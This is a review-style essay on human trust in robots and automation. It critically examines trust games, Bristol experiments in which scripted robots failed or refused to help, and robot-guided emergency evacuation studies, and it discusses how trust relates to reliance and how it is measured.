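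Moving points to the two partners who were often absent was the best choice on the evidence participants had. It was not overtrust, because these partners had returned 75% every time they were available. If participants assumed that this would continue, a point sent to one of them would still earn two-thirds or one-third of a point on average, while a point sent to the always-available partner now earned nothing. Participants then discovered that these two partners had also become less generous, which would explain why the shift was brief.

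Participants changed what they sent to all three partners within about three rounds, although one partner was available only every sixth round. The researchers take this as support for their account, since people's trust in a partner evidently depended on more than their dealings with that partner. That inference is reasonable, but someone simply looking for a better deal would also try the alternatives as soon as their main source of income dried up.

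The version of the model with neither counter also learned from remembered returns, and it fitted badly after the cut, which counts somewhat against the simpler explanation. A model of the same general kind did account for people's decisions about relying on an automated assistant (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021). But the researchers here did not compare their model with one designed to explore when returns fall. It would also have helped to include a partner who returned little from the start, because the actual partners gave participants no real grounds for distrust before the cut.

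Games with only one partner are better evidence that people try to repair trust, because players can't switch to another partner. In the 2016 games, a player who cooperated after being exploited was at least giving the same partner another chance, though some players may only have been checking whether it had changed. *A model of risk and mental state shifts during social interaction* mentions "coaxing", a related behaviour in repeated trust games. If an investor sends only small amounts, the partner may repay far more than a fair share to win the investor back. *The Trust-Building Game* (2025) gives a theoretical version, in which one player earns the other's trust through consistent actions over many rounds.

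### Does it matter whether the partner is a machine?

In the 2021 experiment, half the participants thought their partners were people and half thought they were computer algorithms. This belief made little difference to how many points they sent. After the cut, participants who believed their partners were human reduced their allocations faster, but the effect was tiny, and the researchers doubt it is real. It also contradicts earlier reports that trust in people is more resilient than trust in machines. After the exclusions, only 16 people remained in one group and 17 in the other, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

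Other studies disagree about how much a partner's identity matters. Jessup, Alarcon and colleagues paired 97 people with a human or a robot in a similar investment game and found no difference in the participants' emotional reactions. *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025) found that trust appeared more resilient in repeated trust games with AI than in those with humans. *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026), a review of psychological theories about computer use, cites experiments in which people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a language model. How they cooperated depended on whether the experimenters presented the model as a human or a machine. The 2021 result is therefore weak evidence that people treat human and machine partners alike.

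### Can it be useful to trust too much?

*Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary* uses the model to challenge the usual advice that trust should always match trustworthiness. If two players who keep defecting had well-calibrated trust, both would go on losing points. They can stop losing points only if one cooperates without good evidence that the other will reciprocate. The paper describes this as temporary overtrust and argues that it can benefit both players, because being trusted may make a partner more trustworthy.

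As support, they cite evidence that people with higher cognitive ability tend to trust others more. They argue that if trustworthiness did not depend on trust, cognitive ability should make people's trust more accurate but not higher on average. They infer that people with higher ability make their partners trustworthy by trusting them. But if most people underestimate how trustworthy others are, anyone who judges more accurately will also trust more, even if trusting people does not make them more trustworthy.

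People can also cooperate with an untrustworthy partner without overtrusting it. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma above will otherwise keep defecting. A player who cooperates once while her partner defects loses 4 points instead of 1, which leaves her 3 points worse off in that round. If this persuades her partner to cooperate from then on, and she does the same, she gains 2 points in every later round. With 30 rounds left after the attempt, she could gain 60 points, so the attempt is worthwhile if she thinks it has more than a 5% chance of working.

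Like the firefighter at the valve, she can sensibly rely on a partner she expects to fail, without overtrusting it. The researchers describe this differently, partly because they measure trust by behaviour, such as the number of points sent. Their practical point still holds. A person who relied on partners only as far as their records justified would never take the risk, and might stay in a bad relationship that one risky move could have repaired. The value of that move depends on how many rounds remain. With only one round left after it, the move could gain at most 2 points, less than the 3 it gives up.

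The evidence that attempts to rebuild trust can succeed comes from the original experiment, where some pairs of human players escaped mutual defection. The 2021 experiment could not show a benefit because its partners followed a script and stayed ungenerous whatever the participants did. The researchers acknowledge this but expect that real partners would often recognise such an attempt and respond to it.

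Participants also risked very little by trying. After the cut, those in the 2021 study earned the same on average whether they kept their points or sent them. Those in the 2016 study risked a few points towards a bonus of at most $2. When a failure could injure them, people may be much less willing to give an unreliable partner another chance, but they may also be more willing if they have no other way out. These games cannot show which effect is stronger.

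The argument from reciprocity is weaker for many machines. Showing faith in a robot with a faulty radio will not make it answer a firefighter's calls more often. But the fault may clear, and the firefighter will not find out if she never calls the robot again. That reason alone could make another call worthwhile, if she has time to wait for an answer.

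## What happens when a robot does not help during an emergency task?

The two Bristol experiments measured trust before and after a robot failed to come when called. One was a search for gas leaks with real robots, and the other was a firefighting computer game.

### Three minutes without an answer

Milivojevic and colleagues ran the search for gas leaks over four days in December 2023, in a former department store in Bristol. They invited visitors upstairs to take part, so 20 of the 22 participants were members of the public. The other two were a police officer and a firefighter who had once been an incident commander. No participant had more than limited experience with robots.

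Each participant wore a white hard hat and carried a tablet around a space of about 200 square metres. Ten QR codes at waist height represented gas pipework. Five earned one point each when scanned. The other five displayed a message that the pipe was damaged. The participant then had to call one of two rovers, a red one or a blue one, and wait while it pointed its camera at a second code near the floor for 10 seconds. Each shared check earned five points. Participants could stop whenever they liked, so they didn't strictly have to use the robots, but the shared checks were worth 25 of the 30 points.

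Using a robot also took patience. At their top speed of about 0.4 metres per second, the rovers needed at least 45 seconds to cross the longest side of the space.

The robotic rovers answered every call from half of the participants. For the other half, the tablet reported a possible communications problem after three minutes. For the next three minutes, anyone who called a rover was told it was unavailable, while the experimenters secretly driving the rovers kept them on their usual routes. The tablet then reported that communications were back, and the rovers came when called.

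| Average per participant | Robots always answered | Robots silent for three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trust after the search (0–100) | 81.1 | 60.5 |
| Shared checks completed | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Solo scans | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Messages to the blue robot | 7.3 | 18.1 |
| Messages to the red robot | 5.1 | 17.3 |
| Time taken | 6 min 15 s | 8 min 28 s |

The two groups differed significantly on every measure except the number of shared checks. People whose robots had gone silent trusted them less afterwards but still did most of the work that required the robots.

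The similarity in shared checks is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only five to do and both groups did nearly all of them, which left little room for a difference to appear. With 11 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference of half a check.

There were only five solo codes, so an average of 6.4 solo scans must include repeats or scans of the shared codes. The extra scanning may have been more a way to fill the time than useful work. The extra messages came at least partly from people pressing the call button repeatedly during the outage. One participant recalled, "I just stood there waiting for it and kept calling". Others continued along their route and planned to return to the shared codes later. This may be why the interrupted group took only 2 minutes and 13 seconds longer than the other group, although the outage lasted three minutes.

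When a robot did not answer a call, participants most often tried the other robot first. Neither robot was responding, so participants could not do a shared check until the outage ended.

### Did trust fall?

The average trust scores come from *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues, 2024), which analysed the same experiment mainly to see whether moving in step with a robot is associated with trusting it. The interrupted group's average trust fell from 73.3 before the search to 60.5 after it, a drop of 12.8 points that was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). The final gap between the groups was larger, at 20.6 points. The remaining 8 points or so must come from the other group, whose trust rose during the search or was higher to begin with.

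The researchers may have missed a real fall in scores because they analyzed the before and after scores of 22 people as 44 unrelated scores. Suppose ten people start with scores between 40 and 90, and each ends up exactly five points lower. Comparing each person's two scores would show a perfectly consistent fall. But if the scores are treated as unrelated, the two groups overlap almost completely, and the test might not detect any difference.

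Milivojevic and colleagues got better evidence from two questions they added to the standard questionnaire, about whether the robots had integrity and whether they acted as part of the team. For these questions, they correctly compared the change in one group with the change in the other, and found that both ratings worsened significantly in the interrupted group.

Even so, an average of 60.5 out of 100 is hard to call distrust. Individuals varied a good deal, and a few reported almost no change. The experiment shows that people will go back to robots they trust less than before. Some participants probably went back to robots they distrusted, but the published averages do not show how many.

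### From a faulty radio to a selfish robot

The interviews show more clearly what participants thought had gone wrong. Several looked for another cause even though the tablet had reported a possible communications problem. One participant first assumed a signal fault, or that nobody had programmed the robot to deal with two things at once. After three or four failed calls, "it suddenly became less about capability", and the participant started to wonder about the robot's integrity, although the robot had done nothing in the meantime except fail to come.

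The participant who suspected the robots of selfishness also felt that they had ignored the chain of command, and told the researchers, "I'm in charge". The message that the robot was unavailable seemed rude to some people. Others thought the robots were probably busy with something more important. The few words on the tablet did not make clear which explanation was right. Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues add that some people may have lost trust in the communications link and not in the robots, but the questionnaire could not distinguish between the two.

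Matters were worse if the silent robot was close by. One participant had to wait for the red robot and wondered why the blue one, "right next to me", could not help. Before the outage, participants had favoured nearby robots. When asked how they chose a robot, 14 of the 22 participants mentioned distance, and most worked more with the blue one. This was largely an accident of the set-up. The practice codes lay anticlockwise from the start, so participants tended to set off in that direction, and so did the blue robot. One participant described the blue robot as a teammate. Another thought it moved at almost half the speed of the red one, although the two robots were the same model. Such quick preferences are typical of swift trust.

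When the robots started answering again, some participants were ready to trust them right away. One would go back only to "half trust", knowing that a robot could cut out for a long time. Another gave the system some credit for announcing that communications were back, but thought the message should have come sooner. The participant who preferred to talk about relying on things rather than trusting them explained that technology has to work "to let me do my job". This comes close to describing trust necessity, although the participant was talking about technology in general.

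The harshest comment came from a participant who imagined the same failure in a real emergency: "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead". This person had pressed the button two or three times and thought that one failure was acceptable but two were not. The published results do not link individuals' comments to their actions, so they cannot show whether this participant went on to complete the shared checks, or whether the people who lost the most trust were also the ones who stopped calling.

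Milivojevic and colleagues suggest that participants returned to the shared checks because they were committed to the task. That is plausible, and the points gave them another reason. But a message had already told participants that the fault was over, so many may have expected the robots to come this time. If so, they were not relying on a partner they expected to fail. A harder test would have restored the robots without announcing it.

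### A refusal with and without a reason

Most interviewees thought good communication or an explanation could repair trust. Webb and colleagues tested the value of an explanation in their 2025 game with 38 players, 24 online and 14 in person. Each game lasted about 20 minutes. Players could put out half the fires alone and needed the robot for the rest. Between calls, the robot searched the building on a fixed route, often out of the player's sight.

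Halfway through the game, the robot was called to a shared fire and delayed going for 30 seconds. It sent 19 players only the message "I'm busy". It told the other 19 that it could not come right now and added, "I need to go help someone evacuate the building first". In both versions, the robot was helping a character the player could not see. The rest of the game was the same for everyone.

Players rated their current trust in the robot on screen at nine points, using a scale from 1 to 10. The fourth rating came before the refusal, the fifth just after it and the ninth at the end.

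| Average trust (1–10) | Before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The refusal lowered trust sharply in both groups, by 3.85 points among players who read "I'm busy" and by 3.21 among those who read an explanation. The first group then regained about half of what it had lost, and the second regained nearly all of it. Just after the refusal, average trust in both groups was below the middle of the scale, so the word "distrust" is more reasonable here than at any other point in either experiment.

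The explanation did surprisingly little at first. Webb and colleagues suggest that players react emotionally to being turned down and only later weigh the reason. A simpler cause may also be that a player who knew why the robot was away still had a fire she could not put out. The explanation became more useful once the robot returned and she had to decide what to infer about it from its absence.

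### How strong is the case for explaining?

At the end of the game, the two groups' ratings differed by a statistically significant 1.68 points (p = 0.026). The test suits this comparison because the ratings came from different people. Its result implies that a randomly chosen player who had read the explanation would have given a higher rating than a randomly chosen player from the other group about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. That is a substantial difference, but with 19 players in each group, the true figure could be much smaller or larger.

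The players also completed a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game, and the explanation made almost no difference to how far their scores fell. The average fell by 6.35 points (from 70.59 to 64.24) in the group that read "I'm busy" and by 5.79 points (from 72.20 to 66.41) in the group that read the explanation. Webb and colleagues count it in favour of explaining that only the first fall was statistically significant (p = 0.047 against p = 0.090). But one fall can be significant and the other not, even when they are nearly the same size. To show that the explanation protected trust, they would have had to compare the two falls directly, and these differ by only about half a point out of 100.

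As in the gas search, the researchers compared scores from before and after as though they came from different people, which usually makes a fall harder to detect. A test that measured each person's change might well have found a significant fall in both groups, and the contrast between them would have disappeared. The comparison of the fourth and ninth ratings within each group has the same problem, but it matters less there because the explanation group's average dropped by only 0.06 points, so even a better test would have had almost no average change to detect.

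The case for explaining a refusal therefore rests on the ratings players gave during the game. The questionnaire results may differ partly because players first filled it in before the training session, when they had not yet seen the robot, so their answers recorded what they expected of it. If the game disappointed them for reasons unrelated to the refusal, their scores would have fallen in both groups. The experiment had no third group whose robot always came, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to the refusal.

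The ratings during the game avoid this problem because players had already worked with the robot by the fourth rating. But these ratings depend on a single repeated question, which also appeared right after the robot had refused to come. Some players may have taken this as a hint that their trust should change. The questions about integrity and teamwork support the ratings, since scores on both rose in the explanation group and fell in the other. Webb and colleagues do not report whether those changes were significant.

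They also checked whether some people recover trust less easily than others. After the game, players with more negative personal attitudes towards robots reported lower trust (a correlation of −0.38), although there was no such link beforehand. This was the only significant result among eight correlations, so it could easily be a coincidence.

### Which part of the message helped?

The two messages differed in more than whether they gave an explanation. "I'm busy" is curt and does not say whether the robot will come. The longer message is more polite, and it ends with "first", which implies that the robot will help the player afterwards. It also gives a reason that most people would accept, since few would want a robot to abandon someone in a burning building. Any of these features could have helped trust recover. Testing a message that promised help in 30 seconds but gave no reason would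 have separated some of their effects.

The players could not check the explanation either. A robot that had been idling in a corridor could have sent the same message, and the ratings would presumably have recovered just as well. The experiment measured how people respond to a reassuring reason, not whether it helps them judge if the robot deserves their trust.

Other research suggests that the reason a partner gives for a failure affects how well trust recovers. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), people took part in a simulated military mission behind a partner who led the way and warned of danger. After the team ran into a hazard, the partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting the error repaired people's view of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity,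 while explaining the choice repaired only their view of its ability. It made no difference whether the partner was a virtual human or a robot.

This result may differ from the Bristol one because the robots' choices had different consequences for the person. Both robots explained their choices, but the one in the Bristol game had left the player waiting for 30 seconds in order to rescue somebody, while the partner in the military mission had put speed ahead of the participant's own safety. Someone who hears that explanation learns that her partner will accept a risk to her, which may make her more worried about its next decision. If this is right, an honest explanation will sometimes fail to restore trust because it confirms what the person feared. Webb and colleagues cite a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen that is consistent with this. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust best,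 and blaming the robot's integrity did worst.

An earlier experiment suggests that a robot can sometimes prevent the initial drop in trust. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) trained 82 people to expect a robot to follow a certain path during a virtual mission, then had it leave that path. Trust fell when the robot gave no explanation but stayed stable when it explained the change. However, that robot sent regular updates as it changed course, and nobody had just asked it for help. In the Bristol game, the robot gave its explanation as it refused. An explanation may protect trust better if it comes before the person needs the robot, though the two studies differ in too many ways to establish this.

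The Bristol game also included only one refusal. In the gas search, the participant who had first suspected a fault began to doubt the robot's integrity only after several failed calls. Webb and colleagues mention an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot repeatedly let people down, and no apology, denial, promise or explanation fully restored their trust in its integrity. People may accept a robot's reason once but see it as an excuse if the robot keeps failing them.

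### What would people do if they had a choice?

Players who had read "I'm busy" ended the game with clearly lower trust than the others, but they had to call the robot for the same fires, so their continued use of it is not evidence that their trust had recovered. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this and say that people might have avoided the robot entirely if they had been given the choice.

Having to use the robot may also have helped trust recover. After the refusal, the robot came whenever the player needed it, and all the players saw this because they had to keep calling it. That could explain why even the group that got no explanation regained half of its lost trust. If players had been free to avoid the robot, the most distrustful might never have called it again and would have had no reason to change their minds. Trust may therefore recover faster in experiments like this one than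 among people who can walk away. If a robot kept failing, having to use it could instead reduce trust, since people would see every failure.

Participants in the gas search had more freedom because they could skip the shared checks and go home, so their return to the robots is somewhat more informative. But they still risked only time and points, far less than people risk in a real fire.

*Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (Guo, 2026), separates what people believe about a teammate from how willing they are to depend on it. Participants built figures out of blocks with guidance from a humanlike robot or from a person secretly working with the experimenter. In one round, the teammate gave wrong instructions, then apologised, explained the mistake and promised to do better. Trust in the robot returned to its starting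 level, while trust in the human teammate fell more sharply and did not fully recover.

Willingness to rely on the teammate changed less evenly. For the robot, it seemed to return to its starting level, but the gap between robot and human, which had narrowed after the mistake, widened again. Guo concludes that better beliefs about a robot do not necessarily make people equally willing to rely on it. Every teammate apologised, explained and promised, so it is unclear from the study which of these helped, or whether people simply responded to the next successful round. The study also measured willingness with a questionnaire, and the teammate had made a mistake rather than refused to help.

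The Bristol researchers have not yet tested what people do when they can choose whether to hand a task to the robot or do it themselves. The team first proposed giving participants that choice in 2024, and the 2026 chapter by Webb and Hunt repeats the proposal. The chapter presents a framework for managing trust that aims to keep it good enough for the task. It draws on the gas search but reports no new experiment. The project ended in January 2026, according to *Dr Edmund R Hunt*, the University of Bristol's staff profile of a researcher who worked on both experiments.

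A small change to the firefighting game would let players put out a shared fire alone, but take, say, two minutes longer than with the robot. After a refusal, some would accept the delay and others would call the robot again. By varying the delay, researchers could find out how much time people would give up to avoid a robot they distrust, and whether an explanation reduces that time.

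## Does using or following a robot show that people trust it?

People who follow a robot through a smoke-filled building may trust it. They may also distrust it but follow because they see no other way out, or because they think that following it is part of an experiment. Studies of robot-guided evacuation show how hard it is to tell these cases apart.

### Following a robot that got lost

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot during a staged fire alarm when it had just guided them badly. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed it.

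*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a news release from Georgia Tech, the researchers' university, describes the procedure. The volunteers, mostly college students, did not know the study's true purpose. A brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each of them to a conference room while a hidden researcher controlled it. The robot took an efficient route with half of the participants, but with the other half it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

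Participants filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article in the closed conference room. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They could instead have left through the doorway they had entered by, which had exit signs.

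The figure of 26 out of 26 leaves out four people. According to Engadget's *humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016), two never left the room and the researchers removed another two from the study. Even counting the two who stayed, 26 of 28 people followed the robot.

The researchers then looked for a failure bad enough to stop people following the robot. They tested 16 more people in three variations, which Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, lists in the slides for a talk, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. In one the robot broke down, in another it was immobile, and in the third it gave incorrect guidance during the emergency, pointing to a dark room with furniture in the way. An experimenter told some participants that the robot had broken down.

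R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three used the marked exit. This means 11 of the 16 people in the variations followed it. Only mistakes during the emergency discouraged people from following the robot, and even then some headed for the dark room. The results show that people sometimes behave this way, but each variation had only five or six people, too few to estimate how often.

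A larger study that Wagner also worked on had a similar result. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people, some alone and some in groups. A robot offered to lead them to a more distant and less familiar exit, and 95.28% followed. That percentage matches 101 out of 106 people but can't be a share of all 112, so it apparently leaves out a few participants.

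### Why did they follow it?

The researchers' own explanation in 2016 was overtrust. They suggested that the robot may have become an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency. Participants said they trusted it, and some said they had followed it because of the sign on its side. Wagner has kept to this view. According to the summary of a later talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024), following a robot's directions in an emergency requires trust.

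People who had watched the robot get lost had good reason to trust it less, yet they followed it as readily as everyone else. Perhaps they trusted it so strongly that they ignored the evidence, which would be overtrust. But the same result would appear if their decision had nothing to do with trust.

In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) argue that a person's choice can count as trust only if she recognises an alternative. They define trust as a belief that another party will act to reduce a risk one has taken, and illustrate it with the trust fall, in which a person leans back and relies on a partner to catch her. In the figures on Wagner's slides, standing still is worth 6 points whatever the partner does, while leaning back puts those 6 at risk for a possible 12. Leaning back is evidence of trust because she could have stood still at no risk.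 Wagner and colleagues accept that an observer may see trust in a decision that someone made because they felt they had no other option. They also acknowledge "shades of gray", since social pressure alone can make leaning back feel compulsory.

It is unclear whether the evacuees recognised that they had another way out. They had walked in through the other doorway, and people tend to leave a building the way they came in. But according to Wagner's slides, participants focused on the robot and few noticed the exit sign. There was also smoke in the hallway they had come through, so they may have avoided it because they thought the fire was near the entrance, whatever they thought of the robot. This can't be the whole explanation, because the robot's route also led through smoke, according to Engadget.

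Participants may also have followed the robot for reasons other than trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several that the researchers raised: participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Participants gave the emergency low scores for realism. Someone who does not believe the fire is real risks very little by following a bad guide, so following it is weak evidence that she would trust it in a real fire.

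Gul, Turner and Fuentes (2025), in *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, describe another experiment with the same problem. People followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in research, and saw the robot as an extension of the researchers.

Booth and colleagues did not tell students that they were in an experiment in 2017, so the students can't have been cooperating to help the researchers. As Wagner summarises it, a robot tried to get students to open a secure door soon after they had received a security warning. When the robot had an excuse, 80% let it in. Fifteen people said afterwards that they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. They may not have distrusted the robot much, since they could have considered a bomb without expecting one. Still,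 they had a serious doubt and could have walked away. They may have let the robot in out of politeness.

People in a group may be following each other rather than the robot. Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, point out that evacuees may be more likely to follow other people than a robot. If four people follow the robot, a fifth may go with them while thinking that the robot is lost. The 2023 figure of 95% includes group conditions, so it may include some people who followed the group despite doubting the robot.

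Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If people followed the robot because they had overlooked the marked exit, pointing it out just before the alarm should make many of them use it, but it should matter less if they thought the robot knew best. A plain arrow on the wall pointing to the same back exit would show whether people defer to robots or to any instruction in an emergency. Sounding the alarm after participants had been paid and said goodbye would remove the wish to finish the experiment. Researchers could also ask people which exit they thought was safer, ideally before they had to justify their choice.

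A robot's messages can also make it harder to tell whether the people who follow it trust it. In the team's earlier simulations, the robot sometimes displayed the message "This exit is closer" or "The other exit is blocked". Wagner's slides list both as attempts at trust repair. But someone who trusts the message that the other exit is blocked may follow the robot even if she still thinks it has a poor sense of direction.

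Following a robot is stronger evidence of trust when people who distrust it are less likely to follow. Suppose that half of a group trusts the robot and that 95% of those people follow it. If 90% of the others also follow because they know of no other way out, about 51% of the followers trust the robot, barely more than the 50% in the whole group. If only 30% of the others follow because there is a good alternative, about 76% of the followers trust it. As this invented example shows, a very high rate of following can be poor evidence of trust.

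### Virtual robots and physical ones

The 2016 result surprised the researchers partly because people had behaved differently in simulations. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people navigate a virtual maze and choose whether to use a robot guide. Georgia Tech reports that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes.

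Smoke and a real alarm may have made people in the building more willing to follow the robot, or less able to think of alternatives. The robot's physical presence may also have mattered. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it told them over video. The simulated and staged evacuations differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to say which difference was responsible.

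The question matters for the whole field because much of its evidence comes from simulations. Guo reviewed earlier experiments on trust in robots and found that most used simulations or videos and only one used a physically present robot.

*Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) made a more careful comparison, though without an emergency. Twenty-eight people were asked to guard computer servers in two campus buildings, half in the actual buildings and half in an on-screen copy with the same floor plans, robot patrols and walking speeds. Robots patrolled the server rooms and sent an alert when they detected a hacker. Participants also had to stop the servers from overheating, which they could often do from a monitoring room that showed the robots' camera feeds.

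Trust ratings did not differ significantly between people in the real buildings and people in the virtual version at any stage (p = 0.58 after the last of three trials), but the two groups worked with the robots differently. People in the real buildings mostly stayed in the monitoring room and watched the screens. They often wanted to see intruders for themselves, and one called the robots "glorified security cameras". People in the virtual version patrolled more and more often described the robots as assistants or teammates. They tended to base their trust on whether the alerts had been accurate.

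The groups therefore used the robots differently despite giving similar ratings, but trust may not explain these differences either. Walking between real buildings is tiring, which is a good reason to stay in the monitoring room. Moving an on-screen figure takes no such effort, although several participants found its pace frustrating. With 14 people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference in trust. The researchers who analysed the interviews knew each person's group, which may have influenced the differences they found.

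Even so, the study suggests one way to reconcile the simulated evacuations with the staged one. People could give a virtual robot and a physical robot the same trust rating but treat them differently, because physical surroundings change the consequences of each option.

### How closely do trust and reliance go together?

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research that measured both people's trust in automation and their dependence (reliance) on it. The average correlation across people was "quite low", so people who trusted automation more than others did not necessarily use it more. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

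Trust may still affect use despite the low correlation. The correlation compares different people, and a cautious person may still use a machine more as her own trust grows. Imprecise measures would also lower the correlation. But dependence responds more slowly than trust does, which suggests that something besides trust keeps people using unreliable machines or keeps them from using reliable ones.

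Patton (2023) writes in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* that when automation is always present, trust, the automation's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and people's experience with the automation all affect how much they depend on it. A sceptical person may use a machine because the task is hard, and someone who trusts it may not bother with it for an easy one.

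Compulsion also weakens the correlation between trust and use for a purely statistical reason. In the 2016 evacuation, every participant in the main experiment followed the robot, so following could not correlate with trust, however much trust varied. The correlation weakens less when only some people are forced. Suppose half of the participants in a study trust a machine. If everyone is free to choose, and 80% of those who trust it use it compared with 20% of those who do not, the correlation is 0.6. If half of each group has to use it, use rises to 90% and 60%, and the correlation drops to about 0.35, even though trust affects the free participants' choices as much as before.

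If people often rely on robots because they need to, the correlation should therefore be low, but a low correlation does not show that need is the reason. To show that, researchers would have to record what alternatives people had.

### What can each measure show when use is compulsory?

Questionnaires can measure trust fairly well even when people have to use a robot, because people can still say what they think of it. Webb and Hunt mention a common example, the 14-item version of the Trust Perception Scale that Schaefer developed in 2016. The full scale has 40 items, such as what percentage of the time the robot was reliable. Such items mostly measure how well people think the robot performed, and don't measure whether they would have chosen to use it.

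Questionnaire scores are also hard to compare. Dallas and colleagues picked the 14 items that best suited their scenario, and other researchers pick different ones. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, cited by Webb and Hunt, found that people define some of the words differently and find some questions ambiguous. After a compulsory task, people may also rate a robot harshly because they resent having had no choice, or generously to feel better about having depended on it.

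Ratings taken during the task can reveal changes that a questionnaire at the end would miss. They are particularly useful for studying forced reliance, because researchers can see when someone rated the robot low and then used it anyway, if they link each person's ratings to what that person did next. When people cannot continue without the robot, a low rating may also reflect frustration at being stuck, as it may have in the Bristol firefighting game.

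Researchers can learn a good deal about trust from whether people hand a task over to a robot, but only if those people could do the task themselves without too much difficulty. Otherwise, everyone hands it over, whether or not they trust the robot.

Overrides have a similar weakness. Wagner and colleagues describe experiments by Desai and colleagues in which operators could interrupt a robot that was working autonomously. An operator may never interrupt because she is content with the robot, because she has no control over it, or because her orders forbid her to intervene. In the last two cases, the absence of overrides doesn't show that she trusts the robot. An evacuee, by contrast, can ignore the robot but can't take control of it.

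When people have to use a machine, how much they check it is a better sign of trust than whether they use it, because they can often still choose to keep an eye on it. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, a NASA analysis of three experiments, found that people with more trust in automation looked at it less. Webb and Hunt mention evidence that gaze duration and pupil size can also indicate trust. But a firefighter who is watching the ceiling has little attention to spare for a robot she distrusts. She might also stop checking the robot because she could do nothing about its mistakes, which would look like trust but be closer to resignation.

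Webb and Hunt also propose using movement to gauge trust. In the Bristol gas search, their team examined whether people's movements became synchronised with the robots' as a possible sign of trust. A computer could estimate this synchronisation during a mission without interrupting anyone, and the robot could adjust its behaviour in response. Eye tracking, by contrast, requires special equipment that a team formed in an emergency is unlikely to have.

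A shared task makes people and robots move in synchrony whether or not the people trust the robots. If a firefighter has to meet the robot at every damaged pipe, she will often walk when it moves and stand still when it stops. The layout of the gas search also tended to send participants and the blue robot in the same direction. To measure trust by synchrony, researchers would need to know how much synchrony the task and layout would produce on their own.

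### One task that needs the robot and one that does not

Comparing compulsory with optional use would avoid some of these problems. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, included both in a pilot study based on a puzzle game by Lin, Ng and Sebo. Participants worked with a small talking robot called Misty to find a missing laboratory robot. No human controlled Misty, so they had to cope with its real mistakes.

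In the first task, participants had five minutes to identify a culprit among 24 suspects. Their sole source of information was Misty, which had supposedly seen security footage but could only answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the suspect wore a hat. Misty sometimes misunderstood questions, for instance by treating "orange hair" as different from red hair, and participants who doubted an answer could do little except ask again.

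In the second task, participants had ten minutes to work out the missing robot's location from technical logs. They could ask Misty for help or work alone. Misty had no access to the logs or the solution, so it could offer only general advice.

Heron and Lau compared two versions of Misty. The neutral version mainly answered questions. The responsive version also offered encouragement and guidance when people seemed to be struggling. After both tasks, participants filled in two trust questionnaires, one adapted from Schaefer's scale and one from a scale for industrial robots. The main results cover 24 people:

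| | Neutral robot (10 people) | Responsive robot (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, industrial scale (0–100) | 39 | 67 |
| Trust, Schaefer's scale (0–100) | 59 | 77 |
| Found the culprit (robot required) | 3 | 9 |
| Found the building (robot optional) | 7 | 11 |
| Found the floor (robot optional) | 7 | 13 |
| Found the zone (robot optional) | 5 | 4 |
| Exchanges with the robot, whole session | 34 | 33 |

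Only the differences in trust were statistically significant. The responsive robot's advantage in the compulsory task was large (64% correct versus 30%), but with so few people it could be due to chance. In the optional task, neither version had a consistent advantage.

The two groups averaged about the same number of exchanges with the robot, although their trust in it differed by 18 or 28 points, depending on the questionnaire. We would expect this if need determined how much people used the robot. But the count combines both tasks, so use might still have differed in the optional one, where trust should matter most.

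The two questionnaires also gave conflicting results on whether people distrusted the neutral robot. Its average score was well below the midpoint on the industrial scale but above it on Schaefer's. The industrial scale focuses more on how people felt during the interaction, with items about unease, while on Schaefer's people rate the robot's performance. A study using only one questionnaire could have reported either that people relied on a robot they distrusted or that they trusted it moderately, depending on which it used.

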